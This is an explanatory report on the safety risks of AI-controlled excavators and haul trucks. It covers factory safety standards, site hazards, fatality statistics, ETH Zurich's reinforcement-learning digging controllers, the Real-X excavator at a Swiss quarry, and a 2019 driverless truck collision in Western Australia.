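# Safety risks of AI-controlled construction machinery on real building sites

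## Why a construction site is harder for a robot than a factory floor

AI-controlled construction machinery includes excavators, bulldozers, trucks and similar machines that software operates with nobody in the cab. Some of this software follows routes and rules that engineers wrote by hand, and some learned its behaviour from data. Both kinds of machine now work on live building sites, in quarries and in mines, often close to people on foot and to *crewed machines* (those with a human operator on board).

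Factories have used robots since the 1960s, and the engineering that protects workers from them is mature. But most of it depends on the factory building as much as on the robot. It needs a flat floor, a roof, parts of known shape, and a fence with a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. A construction site has few of these.

### How a factory protects people from a robot arm

A typical factory robot arm is bolted to a concrete floor. It repeats the same movements on parts whose weight, shape and position engineers know in advance. A fence surrounds everything the arm can reach, and the only way in is a gate with a switch wired to the robot's controls. When someone opens the gate, the switch breaks a circuit, the drives lose power and the brakes clamp the joints. The arm restarts only after the person has left, shut the gate and pressed a reset button outside the fence.

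The halt in that sequence is a *protective stop*, which happens automatically when a person or object comes too close or the controls detect a fault. Unlike an emergency stop, it does not require somebody to press a button.

The current international safety rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, revised in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, including protection against unexpected start-up; interlocks such as gate switches; emergency, protective and normal stops; and mechanical or software limits on how far the arm can move. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the robot at work. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* defines a "robot application" as the robot together with its tool, intended use, task program and workpiece, and a "robot cell" as an application safeguarded to protect people. A cell doesn't need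 a fence, because a light curtain or a floor-level laser scanner can trigger the same stop as a gate switch.

*Functional safety* is the engineering discipline of showing that a safety function, such as a stop, is as reliable as required. Engineers grade that reliability in "performance levels" from a to e. At level d, the chance of a dangerous failure in each hour of operation is between one in ten million and one in a million. The previous edition of ISO 10218 often required level d for every safety function, according to *More safety for humans and machines* by SICK, a German maker of safety sensors. The 2025 edition sets the level separately for each function, based on the risk.

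Two features of this arrangement matter a great deal outdoors. The gate switch only has to register that a gate has moved, which is much easier than recognising a person. The fence also works whatever the robot's program does, so if an engineer replaced a good program with a terrible one, someone standing outside would be about as safe as before, apart from the risk of thrown parts. The safety argument for a factory robot therefore hardly depends on how intelligent the robot is.

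ISO 10218 does not cover non-industrial robots. Their makers can still use its principles, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Separate standards and legal duties apply to earthmoving machines.

### What an excavator is

The lower half of a crawler excavator is an undercarriage with two steel tracks. The upper half carries the engine, the cab, a heavy counterweight and, at the front, the digging arm. It can turn a full circle in either direction on a large ring bearing. The arm has a thick first section called the boom, a forearm called the stick, and a bucket at the end. An excavator in the common 20 to 25 tonne class can reach 9 to 10 metres from its centre and dig 6 to 7 metres deep. Excavators range from garden machines of under 2 tonnes to mining machines of several hundred tonnes.

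Oil under pressure drives nearly all of this machinery. The engine turns pumps, a joystick (or a computer in its place) opens a valve, and oil flows into a cylinder that pushes the boom. The arm follows the command with a varying delay of up to a few tenths of a second. Cold oil lengthens the delay, and a heavy load can too. Because several cylinders draw on the same pumps, curling the bucket can also slow the boom. An electric factory arm has none of these problems and returns to the same point within a fraction of a millimetre.

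The delay matters for safety because the machine swings quickly. At full speed its upper half turns about 11 times a minute, so with the arm stretched out to 9 metres, the bucket moves at roughly 10 metres per second. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, the bucket travels 2 metres before any braking starts. The counterweight swings round on the other side at the same time and can crush someone against a wall or a parked truck.

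### Five factory assumptions that fail outdoors

| Site condition | Factory assumption that fails | Consequence for an excavator or truck |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and ground | The base stays fixed on a level floor | The machine can tip, sink or slide, even after a stop |
| Weather | Grip, light and temperature stay the same | Stopping distance and hydraulic delay change during the day |
| Dust | Safety sensors have a clear view | Dust can hide a person, or look like one |
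| Buried utilities | Engineers know every object the tool will touch | The bucket can hit a pipe or cable that nobody can see |
| Nearby workers | Nobody is within reach while the machine runs | People and crewed machines share the working area |

An excavator stays upright as long as its combined weight acts between its tracks. On a sideways slope of angle θ, the line of that weight moves downhill by *h* tan θ, where *h* is the height of the centre of mass. If *h* is 1.2 metres, a 15-degree slope moves the line about 0.3 metres, out of the roughly 1.2 metres between the machine's centre line and its track. The remaining margin shrinks if the operator swings a full bucket out on the downhill side or one track sinks into soft fill. The machine also digs away the ground near it, so a morning survey may be wrong by the afternoon.

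Factory safety relies on stopping the machine, because a robot arm that has stopped is in a safe state. On a building site, stopping doesn't always remove the danger. A truck with locked wheels may keep sliding down a greasy ramp, and an excavator that halts with a loaded bucket over a trench leaves the load above anyone in the trench. Stopping when in doubt is still a decent rule on a building site, but it isn't enough on its own.

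A factory robot works under a roof, so its stopping time does not change with the weather. Outdoors, halving the grip of the ground doubles a machine's braking distance from a given speed. Frost also thickens hydraulic oil, and low sun blinds cameras. Makers usually handle this by stating an *operational design domain*, the conditions (ground, weather, task, people present) in which they intend a machine to work without a driver. A maker can easily exclude heavy rain from that domain, but a person or sensor then has to detect when the rain has become heavy.

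Dust is common on construction sites because digging, tipping and driving on dry ground all raise it. A laser scanner measures distance by timing reflected light, and dust reflects light too. If the software treats every reflection as an obstacle, the machine keeps stopping and the crew comes under pressure to turn the sensitivity down. If the software filters out whatever looks like dust, it may also filter out part of a person standing in the dust.

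**Buried utilities.** The definition of a robot application includes the workpiece, which in a factory comes with a drawing. An excavator's workpiece is the ground, and under a street it contains gas pipes, water mains and power cables whose recorded positions may be far off or missing. A camera cannot see them, and the robot may be unable to tell a pipe from a stone by the resistance on the bucket until the damage is done. A broken gas main also endangers people in the houses alongside, and keeping workers back from the excavator does not protect those residents.

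The most important assumption behind a factory robot's cell is that no workers are nearby, since the rest of the cell's design depends on it. Excavation crews work within reach of the bucket because their jobs require it. Someone guides the bucket, someone lays pipe in the trench, a surveyor checks levels and a truck driver waits for a load. One safeguard is a *geofence*, a software boundary that the machine may not cross, but it doesn't stop people from walking up to the machine. Another is an *exclusion zone*, an area that people must stay out of while driverless machines work in it. Without a physical barrier, the zone depends on people obeying it and on somebody having chosen a safe separation distance. If the crew has to enter the zone to do its work, the machine must either wait or detect people reliably.

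In a factory, a switch on the fence gate stops the robot when someone opens it, so the robot doesn't have to detect people. On an open site, software has to detect them from camera images and laser scans, and a person could be killed if it fails.

### Remote-controlled, programmed and learned machines

News reports call almost any machine with an empty cab "autonomous." At least four kinds of machine fit that description, and an accident with one kind may reveal little about another.

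A person still makes the judgements and steers every movement of a *remote-controlled* machine, either from the edge of the site or over a video link from another city. The operator has a narrower view than from the cab and gets the picture slightly late. A *remote supervisor*, by contrast, watches one or more driverless machines from elsewhere and can intervene.

A *programmed* machine follows routes or movement sequences that engineers have set, with no one steering. It usually navigates by satellite positioning and stops when its sensors detect something in the way. Driverless haul trucks in mines mostly work like this. An accident with such a truck is good evidence about wet ground, braking, traffic rules and the habits of human crews, but only indirect evidence about machines that learn.

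The third kind has *learned one task*. It uses a *learned control policy*, which is software trained to turn sensor readings into machine movements instead of following hand-written rules. A digging policy might take in joint angles and oil pressures many times a second and output valve commands. Ordinary software can still handle everything else, such as driving to the trench, choosing where to dig and stopping for people.

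A common way to train such a policy is *reinforcement learning*, in which the software learns by trial and error and earns a reward for good outcomes. This usually happens in simulation, because the early movements are more or less random and would be dangerous on a real 20-tonne machine. A full bucket raises the simulated excavator's score, a stall or a tipped machine lowers it, and over a very large number of attempts the training procedure shifts the policy towards movements that scored well. But simulated soil only roughly matches real ground, such as wet clay with boulders in it. The difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real machine is called the *sim-to-real gap*, and it can affect a digging machine's safety as well as its performance.

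An *end-to-end model* is a trained network, or a trained chain of networks, that turns sensor data into machine movement. Developers often train such models on recordings of human operators, and a single model can in principle learn digging, loading and repositioning from the same recordings. However, engineers may find no intermediate step to check. An investigator can look for the rule that let a programmed truck drive on, but an end-to-end model may have no such rule. Testers therefore have to judge it by how it behaves over many trials, including in situations that were rare or absent in the training data.

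Trained networks are hard to assess with the methods of functional safety. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a brake valve will fail because laboratories have measured how those parts wear out, but no comparable data give the chance per hour that a trained network will misjudge a slope. The standard answer is a *safety layer*, a separate, simpler system that can limit or stop the machine whatever the learned policy commands. Like the factory fence, it lets the safety argument rest on a part that engineers can analyse.

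A safety layer is a sound idea, but three of the five site conditions limit it. It can react only to what its own sensors detect, so it is less reliable in dust and even less reliable underground. Its strongest action is usually to stop the machine, which may not be enough on a slope.

### How many people conventional machines kill

Crewed machines also kill people, and any claim that driverless ones are safer or more dangerous needs those deaths as a baseline. The latest American figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, gives the totals for Great Britain in *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Cardinus, a safety company, lists HSE's counts by type of accident.

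| Kind of death, all industries | United States, 2024 | Great Britain, April 2025 to March 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Struck by a vehicle (US: people on foot only) | 369 | 24 |
| Off-road vehicle overturn | 98 | no separate figure |
| Collapse or engulfment | 80 | 18, including overturns |
| Running powered equipment or moving machinery | 213 | 10 |
| All work deaths | 5,070 | 126 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers (US: full-time equivalents) | 3.3 | 0.37 |

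The two columns measure different things. The American total includes crashes on public roads, homicides and drug overdoses at work, while HSE leaves out road traffic accidents. The categories also do not match the hazards of an excavator neatly. In the United States, a worker hit by a swinging bucket would probably count under running equipment, not as a pedestrian.

Construction Owners' *Construction deaths fall in 2024* puts American construction deaths in 2024 at 1,034, or 9.2 per 100,000 full-time workers. Of these, 161 were in "contact incidents", which include both collapses and running equipment. The best count of people struck by machines is for 2023 and comes from the *Data Bulletin* (2026) of CPWR, the Center for Construction Research and Training in Maryland. Citing that bulletin, Roads & Bridges' *Transportation incidents remain leading cause of construction worker fatalities*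 (2026) reports that vehicles and mobile equipment killed 65 construction workers on foot in 2023, down from 87 in 2012. Another 26 died in off-road vehicle incidents, which include overturns. Most of the vehicles were not earthmoving machines, since off-road and industrial vehicles made up only about 7% of the vehicle-related deaths, far behind road trucks and cars.

Roads & Bridges gives the death rate for all transport incidents as 2.1 "per 10,000" full-time workers, but CPWR's own record gives fatal rates per 100,000. CPWR's unit must be right, because the 256 transport deaths in 2023, at 2.1 per 100,000, imply about 12 million workers, which is roughly the size of the American construction workforce. A rate of 2.1 per 10,000 would imply only 1.2 million.

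The Department of Labor (2024) recorded 39 deaths from trench collapses nationwide in 2022 and 15 in 2023. Equipment World's *12 Trench Collapse Deaths in 2025 So Far; OSHA Urges Increased Safety* (2025) reports 13 in 2024 and at least 12 in 2025 by late July. These are totals, not rates per worker or per trench. Deaths in 2022 were a record high, so comparisons that start there make later years look better.

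SafetyWorks Maine's *Worker Fatalities at Road Construction Sites*, which draws on federal data from 2011 to 2022, attributes 47% of deaths at these sites to vehicles striking workers and 4% to trench and excavation collapses. About two in ten of the deaths involved a reversing vehicle. Good sensors could plausibly help prevent these reversing deaths, whether or not there is an operator in the cab.

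In British construction, 25 workers died in 2025/26, a rate of 1.23 per 100,000 workers, according to Clark, in *Construction deaths halve in two years*. Falls from height caused 12 of these deaths, so vehicles, machines, collapses and all other causes together account for the other 13. Two years earlier the total was 51. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) gives an average rate of 1.92 over the five years to March 2025. Counts this small can vary widely from year to year. Across all British industries, moving vehicles killed 14 workers in 2024/25, according to provisional figures in HSE's *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25 (RIDDOR)*, and 24 the year after. A firm that introduced driverless trucks in a year like 2024/25 could look good or bad by luck alone, so multi-year averages are a better basis for comparison.

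None of these publications gives deaths per machine-hour. At most, they give deaths per worker. Working hours are only a very rough substitute for machine-hours. In the American statistics, a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year, so 65 deaths among some 12 million full-time workers is about one death per 370 million hours worked. But that total includes the hours of roofers, electricians and office staff who were nowhere near an excavator, and the statistics don't include how long any machine was running. The true rate per machine-hour must be higher, but how much higher can't be calculated from these figures.

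This gap is awkward because functional safety counts dangerous failures per hour of operation, and the makers of driverless machines tend to report hours of operation too. Even with figures per hour of operation, a fleet would need about 3*N* hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below one death in *N* hours, and no young fleet will have run that long. Near misses and protective stops happen far more often than deaths, so they could support a comparison much sooner if the operators of crewed and driverless machines recorded them in the same way.

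## A learned digging controller, from ETH Zurich's test excavator to a Swiss quarry

Excavators with learned controllers are too new for accident figures to show how safe they are, so most of the evidence comes from how engineers trained and tested them. ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, has published a detailed record of both. Since 2020 its Robotic Systems Lab, under Marco Hutter, has used reinforcement learning to train excavator controllers and has tested them on a real 12-tonne machine. Gravis Robotics, an ETH spin-off, has since helped build a larger driverless excavator, which in June 2026 was digging a trench at a former quarry in Tuggen, in the canton of Schwyz.

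### From moving the arm to filling the bucket

An excavator's arm responds late and unevenly to its valves, which makes it hard to control with equations alone. Egli and Hutter first took up this problem in *Towards RL-Based Hydraulic Excavator Automation* (2020). Pascal Egli's doctoral thesis, *Learning-Based Excavator Automation* (2024), explains the method. The engineers recorded the machine at work and trained a neural network to predict its movements. They then used that network as a simulator to train the control policy. Besides the recordings, they needed only the distances between the arm's joints.

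The first policy always lagged behind its target because it moved only when there was a gap to close. It also ignored the bucket's angle. *A General Approach for the Automation of Hydraulic Excavator Arms* (2022) describes a more general version of the method. Once Egli and Hutter included the bucket's speed and angle, the learned controller followed a path more accurately than a commercial grading controller that experts had tuned by hand.

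Digging is harder than moving through air, because soil resists the bucket and can change within a single scoop. In *Soil-adaptive excavation using reinforcement learning* (2022), Egli, Gaschen and colleagues addressed this with a policy that had to fill the bucket without stalling the arm or lifting the machine off the ground. It assumed flat ground and received no soil measurements. The team trained it only in simulation, as *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) notes, and then ran it on the real excavator.

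*Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* (2024), by Egli, Lorenzo Terenzi and Hutter, added the terrain's shape and a maximum depth to the controller so that the machine could dig to a design. The team connected this controller to a planning system and dug a complete trench.

Two papers from 2025 extended this work. In *ExT*, Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues trained one network to dig, recover from a jam, dump the load and move the arm to the next digging point. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues trained a policy to pick up large rocks with an ordinary digging bucket.

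### What the policy senses and commands

The *ExT* network receives 44 numbers at each step of digging. They include the position, speed and torque (turning force) of the arm's joints, the previous command, and the bucket's position, angle, depth in the soil and fill level. Five give the height of the soil and five the maximum depth allowed. Two give the machine's fore-and-aft tilt, but none gives its sideways tilt. The list contains no camera images and nothing about people or vehicles.

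The network outputs four speeds, one each for the boom, the stick, a telescopic section of the arm and the bucket. Conventional control software then calculates the electric currents that open the valves. The boulder policy also turns the cab, and it issues six commands a second. At 0.6 metres per second, the bucket travels 10 centimetres between commands.

These inputs don't include the soil type, so the policy has to react to resistance as the bucket meets it, mainly through the joint torques, which the machine estimates from oil pressure. On the real excavator, Grütter and colleagues found that the bucket went straight into soft ground but dragged along the surface of hard ground, on a horizontal path about 40% longer. The policy learned to do this without a hand-written rule, because dragging scored better in hard simulated soil.

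This kind of adaptation is valuable because no survey can record the soil in every scoop. It also means the policy can respond to something only after the bucket has pressed against it.

### Simulated soil

Simulating every grain of soil would be too slow for training that needs years of practice. The ETH teams use a formula from 1964, the fundamental equation of earth-moving, which estimates the force needed to push a blade through soil. In its usual form it is

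$$F = w\,(\gamma d^2 N_\gamma + c\,d\,N_c + c_a\,d\,N_a + q\,d\,N_q)$$

Here *w* is the width of the blade and *d* its depth. For the soil, γ is the weight per cubic metre, *c* is the cohesion (how strongly the soil sticks together), *c*ₐ is the adhesion to the metal, and *q* is any load resting on the surface. The *N* factors depend on friction and the angle of the blade.

The type of soil makes a large difference. For a bucket 1.4 metres wide at a depth of 20 centimetres, in the soft and hard soils that Grütter and colleagues simulated, the weight term before the *N* factors is about 1.1 kilonewtons in either soil, equal to the weight of roughly 110 kilograms. The cohesion term is zero in the soft soil and 29 kilonewtons, or the weight of about 3 tonnes, in the hard soil.

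A policy trained in only one soil would probably dig well only in that soil. The teams therefore draw new soil properties at random during training, a technique called *domain randomisation*. In *ExT*, cohesion ranges from 0 to 100 kilopascals, roughly from dry sand to stiff clay, and the soil's internal friction angle ranges from 17 to 46 degrees. The ground profile, the permitted depth, the machine's starting position, adhesion and friction against the bucket also vary. Zhai and colleagues collected 150,000 successful digs under these conditions, equal to about 15 days of continuous digging on a real machine.

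Grütter and colleagues also randomised features of the machine and the rocks. Each simulated attempt had its own control delay of up to 1.2 seconds, so the policy had to learn to cope with late responses. The simulated rocks were modelled on 3D scans of 50 real ones, with varied size, mass and friction. Training amounted to about eight years of simulated experience.

These ranges are the closest thing the policy has to an operational design domain for soil, but they are hard to use as one because a site manager can see that the ground is wet but not how cohesive it is.

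Zhai and colleagues tested the policies outside the ranges used in training. They tried a simulated soil whose friction against the bucket was 0.40 radians, above the training maximum of 0.38, and whose resistance to being pushed apart was 5% above its training maximum. They also tried a smaller bucket and a stepped digging profile. Success rates fell in the new conditions until the team trained the policies further. The large *ExT* network recovered after 600,000 simulated steps. The smaller digging policy needed 115 million and lost much of its skill in the original conditions. After such an update, engineers would have to repeat their old tests as well as run new ones.

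The soil formula calculates the force on the bucket in a vertical slice in line with the arm. It has no term for a trench wall caving in or a hillside starting to slip, so training with it does not expose a policy to either, and more randomisation cannot fix that.

### The reward for lifting a boulder

During training, the policy earns or loses points at every step of each simulated attempt. Grütter and colleagues list thirteen terms.

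| What earns or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cab points towards the boulder | +0.005 |
| Bucket is close to the boulder | +0.01 |
| Bucket is beneath the boulder | +0.01 |
| Boulder is in the bucket | +0.075 |
| Boulder is in the bucket and the bucket has curled to hold it | +0.05 |
| Boulder is in the bucket and near the target height | +0.05 |
| Success (once, at the end) | +20 |
| Abrupt change of command | −0.005 |
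| Bucket faster than 0.6 metres per second | −0.1 |
| Turning the cab | −0.005 |
| Turning the cab with the bucket in the soil | −0.025 |
| Scooping out of line with the boulder | −0.0125 |
| Failure (once, at the end) | −0.5 |

An attempt succeeds when the boulder is in the bucket, the bucket has curled past 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) and the boulder is half a metre above the soil. The small rewards guide the policy towards this state, because random movements would almost never reach it.

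An attempt also ends after 29 seconds, or as soon as the policy breaks one of five limits. The excavator's base may not move faster than 0.1 metres per second, and the bucket may not move faster than 1.2 metres per second. Each joint has a speed limit, the boulder must not fall, and the bucket must not meet the soil at the wrong angle. The paper defines the bucket's speed relative to the turning cab. Read literally, this excludes the speed the bucket gains when the whole upper body swings. Only the joint speed limit and the turning penalties restrain that speed.

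The team made the task harder in five stages, advancing the policy each time it succeeded in more than 80% of its last 1,000 attempts. In the first stage, they switched off the limit on the bucket's angle so that the policy could learn to lift before it learned to scoop properly.

The reward for success is 40 times the penalty for failure. Suppose a cautious policy lifts 80 boulders in 100 attempts and runs out of time on the other 20, while a hasty policy lifts 85 and breaks a limit 15 times. Leaving aside the small step-by-step terms, the cautious policy scores about 1,600 and the hasty one about 1,692, so training would favour the hasty one. Keeping the failure penalty low makes sense because a policy penalised heavily for mistakes may learn to stay still. But a half-point penalty only discourages the policy from breaking limits, so an engineer could not rely on it to protect anyone.

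In a hypothetical case, which none of the papers reports, a worker kneels behind a rock to free a strap caught beneath it. The bucket approaches at 0.5 metres per second, slides under the rock, curls and lifts, crushing the worker's hand against the stone. In the simulator, the same movement would earn the full reward for success. It would incur no penalty, because the bucket moved slowly, the commands were smooth and the cab didn't turn while digging.

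The simulated world contains an excavator, a rock, a surface and the force of the soil. Adding a fourteenth term to penalise hitting people would have no effect unless the simulation also contained people and the policy had inputs it could use to detect them. Even then, training would make hitting people less likely but would not rule it out.

Leaving people out is defensible in a research project on picking up rocks, but it means someone has to build and test the protection for people separately.

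### Limits inside and outside the learned policy

A limit that ends a simulated attempt only changes what the policy learns. Stopping a real excavator takes a safety layer with its own sensor, its own logic and a way to cut the hydraulic flow. The next table sorts the hazards by how the boulder and *ExT* papers deal with them.

| Hazard | What training does about it | Fixed limit outside the policy |
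|---|---|---|
| Bucket moves too fast | Penalty, then end of the attempt | None described |
| Excavator shifts on its base | End of the attempt | None described |
| Bucket digs below the permitted depth | The depth is an input, and exceeding it counts as failure | None described |
| Bucket jams on a hidden object | The policy learns to open the bucket and retreat | None described |
| Arm hits a truck or a wall | Nothing | None described |
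| Person comes within reach | Nothing | None described |

The papers describe the learned behaviour but not a safety layer. The researchers presumably kept an emergency stop within reach while testing the 12-tonne excavator.

The policy runs alongside some ordinary software. In the boulder tests, a fixed rule set very small turning commands to zero, and a person chose the target by clicking five pixels in the camera image. In *ExT*, a simple program controlled the switch from digging to dumping. These parts help organize the task, but they don't check whether a movement is safe.

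The policy receives the maximum depth as an input and learns to respect it, but this is not a hard limit. In 1,000 random simulated digs, the *ExT* network succeeded 98.8% of the time and broke at least one of the task's constraints in the other 1.2%. That is a good result for shaping a trench, but if a gas pipe lay just below the permitted depth, the site would need a separate limit that could block the policy's command.

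Recovery from a jam has a similar weakness, because it starts only after the bucket has hit something strong enough to stop it. Zhai and colleagues hid immovable objects in the simulated soil and had a person steer the arm free after each of 2,000 collisions. The network learned from recordings of these recoveries to detect a stall from the arm's joint sensors, open the bucket and pull back. It succeeded in 99.5% of simulated tests, and it freed the real excavator from a buried rock. The paper also gives pipes as an example of an immovable object, but a plastic pipe might break before it stopped the bucket.

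A related ETH project put one safeguard, obstacle avoidance, outside the learned controller. Spinelli, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Robotic Material Handling*, automated a 40-tonne machine that moves loose material with a hanging gripper. Laser scanners map the obstacles around the machine, a conventional planner finds a path that avoids them, and the learned controller follows that path. An earlier learned controller for this type of machine worked only in free space and ignored obstacles.

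This arrangement lets engineers inspect the path before the arm moves, but it still depends on the scanners detecting the obstacle and the controller staying close enough to the path. Spinelli and colleagues therefore trained the controller to keep its tracking error within bounds and to damp the swing of the gripper. The clearance around an obstacle has to be larger than the tracking error and the swing combined.

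### Tests on the real excavator

All the ETH digging tests used a 12-tonne machine, which the two papers from 2025 identify as a Menzi Muck M545, a "walking" excavator with wheels on adjustable legs instead of tracks. On this machine, the 2024 digging controller worked in a wide range of soils, and its developers describe its performance as competitive with a professional operator's.

Grütter and colleagues ran 40 trials with boulders about 0.4 and 0.7 metres across, ten in each of four conditions. A person with around 300 hours of excavator experience did the same tasks.

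| Rock and soil | Policy in simulation | Policy on the real machine | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, soft | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large, soft | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small, hard | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large, hard | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| All | 94% | 70% | 83% |

The policy lifted 28 of 40 rocks and the operator lifted 33. With so few trials, a difference of five could easily be luck. We also can't infer much about professionals from this comparison, because the operator's 300 hours of experience equal only a couple of months of full-time work.

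From simulation to the real machine, the success rate fell by about 12 percentage points in soft soil and by 36 in hard soil, a drop too large to be due to chance. Randomised soil narrowed the gap but did not close it. The true gap may be wider still, because the large rocks in the simulation were 0.8 to 1.0 metres across and so should have been harder to lift than the real ones.

Most failures happened because the sensors lost sight of the rock. The camera and laser scanner sit on the cab, so the arm and bucket block their view during the final approach and can hide a small rock completely. The human operator remembered where the rock was, but the policy had only 20 laser points per rock and lost track of it. In other trials, the rock slid along hard ground, jammed against the side of the bucket or fell from an overfull bucket as it rose.

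A dropped rock, which the research team counts as a failed trial, could kill someone standing below. A round rock 0.7 metres across weighs about 450 kilograms at the density the team assumed.

The team also tested a policy based on the earlier digging controllers on the boulder task, but only in simulation. It picked up 86% of small rocks in soft soil, where an ordinary scoop tends to collect them anyway, but none of the large rocks in hard soil. A controller that fills a bucket about as well as a professional can still fail at a similar-looking task, so its record on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

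*ExT* came closest to normal work. On the M545, the network completed six full cycles of digging, dumping and moving back, averaging 36 seconds and 0.96 cubic metres per cycle. It started digging about 11 centimetres from the intended spot and dumped the soil about 6 or 7 centimetres from the target, which is ample accuracy for a large trench.

In simulation, a network trained only to move the arm missed its target by an average of 0.5 centimetres under ideal conditions, and by 42 centimetres when the researchers added delays and noise. Training on all four tasks cut the 42-centimetre error to about 5. On the real excavator, the arm-only network missed by about 11 centimetres on average and the four-task network by about 2, and the researchers used the four-task network for the six full cycles. A rival type of network, which they did not use on the real machine, had an average simulated error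 of 3.8 centimetres, but that excludes one failed attempt in which the bucket ended up more than 10 metres off target. One such movement hardly matters for productivity, but it would be the most important of these results in a safety assessment.

### Gravis Robotics and the Real-X

Several people connect the ETH papers to the commercial machine. Dominic Jud, a co-author of the 2022 soil-adaptive paper, co-founded Gravis Robotics and is its chief technology officer. The boulder paper lists Gravis as Egli's employer. The company sells learning-based control systems and kits that convert ordinary excavators into driverless ones.

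Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November that Gravis was active in seven countries and had begun work on a Taylor Woodrow project at Manchester Airport. The outlet called this the United Kingdom's first large-scale use of autonomous excavation on an active construction site. Flannery, a British plant-hire firm, was to rent out excavators already fitted with Gravis equipment.

The Real-X is a joint product of Gravis and Develon, the Korean excavator maker formerly called Doosan Construction Equipment. It can dig trenches, do bulk earthworks and load trucks. According to HeavyQuip Magazine's *Develon, Gravis and Holcim Join Forces for Autonomous Excavation* (2025), it can run autonomously, by remote control or with an operator at the joysticks. Because the machine has all three modes, anyone who climbs into the cab has to be certain that the software is no longer controlling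 it.

MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* describes the machine's handover in Tuggen in June 2026. KIBAG, a Swiss building materials and construction company with about 2,000 construction machines, owns the Real-X, a Develon DX225LC-7X crawler excavator. Visitors watched it dig with nobody in the cab or steering it remotely.

MHW Magazine calls this the first time an autonomous Develon excavator has worked on a live construction site, and Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* calls KIBAG the first company to put a Real-X into practical use. Whether it was the first may depend on the definition, since Robotics and Automation News had said seven months earlier that Gravis's Develon equipment was already in use in the United Kingdom and, most recently, with KIBAG.

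The quarry has closed and KIBAG is restoring the land. The excavator is digging a trench 300 metres long, 6 metres wide and 3 metres deep, which KIBAG will fill mainly with rocky material to help stop the foot of the hill from slipping. The site manager, Gabriel Hasler, told MHW Magazine that the machine was doing "an exceptional job".

According to the report, a technical supervisor oversees the machine, and its use is limited to KIBAG's private land because the rules for autonomous construction machinery in public spaces are still unclear.

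Private land keeps passers-by away and simplifies the legal position. It makes no difference to a KIBAG employee who walks up to the bucket.

How much safety a supervisor adds depends partly on whether they stand beside the trench with a stop button or watch a screen some distance away, perhaps with other duties. It also depends on how fast the bucket moves. If a supervisor needs one second to react, a bucket moving at 0.6 metres per second, the speed ETH encouraged in the boulder training, travels 60 centimetres before they respond, while one swinging at an ordinary excavator's full speed travels about 10 metres.

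Coverage of the handover describes the machine's work and the companies behind it, but doesn't establish whether the machine would stop for a worker. Assessing its safety functions would require knowing which sensors detect people, at what distance a person triggers a protective stop, what performance level the stop achieves, and in what weather and ground conditions the makers allow the machine to run. Develon and Gravis may have this information, which news reports wouldn't usually include.

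### What changed between the test field and the quarry

**The machine is different.** ETH's excavator can level itself with its adjustable legs, while a DX225LC-7X sits on tracks, tilts with the ground and is roughly twice as heavy. Zhai and colleagues point out that moving an earlier learned arm controller to a new excavator meant collecting new data on its joints and retraining from scratch. Their own network adapted to a different bucket, but only in simulation, and they leave a wider range of excavators to future work. Gravis has evidently made the change, since its equipment runs on commercial machines. The ETH papers show that Gravis's approach is plausible, but they contain no measurements of the Tuggen machine and don't establish which of its movements come from a learned policy.

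**The ground is less predictable.** KIBAG is digging out what Hasler calls "poor-quality material" at the foot of a hill that could slip. The ETH experiments show that a learned controller can adjust to soils of different strength, but that it performs worse in hard ground and in conditions it wasn't trained on. They don't cover the hill's stability. Digging at the foot of a slope removes some of the material that holds it up, and the ETH soil model cannot represent that effect.

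On a conventional site, a geotechnical engineer would judge the slope, and an operator might notice a crack opening or the ground starting to move. At Tuggen, the supervisor has to notice these signs. But the cab is empty, so a slip that buried the excavator would not bury an operator.

Other people share the site with an excavator, but neither the boulder trials nor the *ExT* trials measured what happens when somebody walks within reach of the arm. Develon also intends its autonomous excavators to work with crewed machines. At the ConExpo trade show, one shared a demonstration with a bulldozer, according to Equipment World's *Watch Develon’s New 27-Ton Excavator Run Autonomously With Gravis Robotics Kit*. The published digging experiments do not test autonomous and crewed machines working together.

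With vertical sides, the trench would have a volume of 5,400 cubic metres. Digging it would take more than 5,000 scoops of about one cubic metre each, far more than the six complete cycles in the *ExT* field test. If 1.2% of the scoops went wrong, as in the *ExT* simulation, there would be about 65 failures along the trench. Most would probably be harmless, such as a stall or a cut slightly too deep. The site could count the harmful ones by recording each time the supervisor stepped in and why.

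## Slopes and wet ground: driverless trucks that slid in Western Australia

At Tuggen, somebody has to notice if the hill starts to move. Open-pit mines in Western Australia have similarly relied on people to notice when a road has become too wet for driverless haul trucks, the very large off-road trucks that carry ore and waste rock. These fleets have run long enough that the public record includes cases where nobody noticed in time.

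At about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, heavy rain was falling at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine that BHP runs in the Pilbara region. An empty driverless truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. When they collided, the empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Nobody was working nearby and nobody was hurt.

Andrew Chaplyn, the state regulator's director of mines safety, gave this account in ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines attract Department of Mines*. According to another news report, *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*, both trucks lost traction. Bulk Handling Review's *BHP autonomous trucks collide in the Pilbara* reports that BHP blamed rain damage to the road surface and had the mine running again within hours.

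BHP already had a procedure for slowing the trucks in bad weather. It told the regulator that it hadn't applied the procedure because the weather changed suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated.

A central system reserved a stretch of road for each Jimblebar truck, which followed a programmed route along a mapped lane and braked if its sensors detected an obstacle. The trucks did not use a learned control policy to steer, but the friction between a tyre and a wet road is the same for any driver, human or automated.

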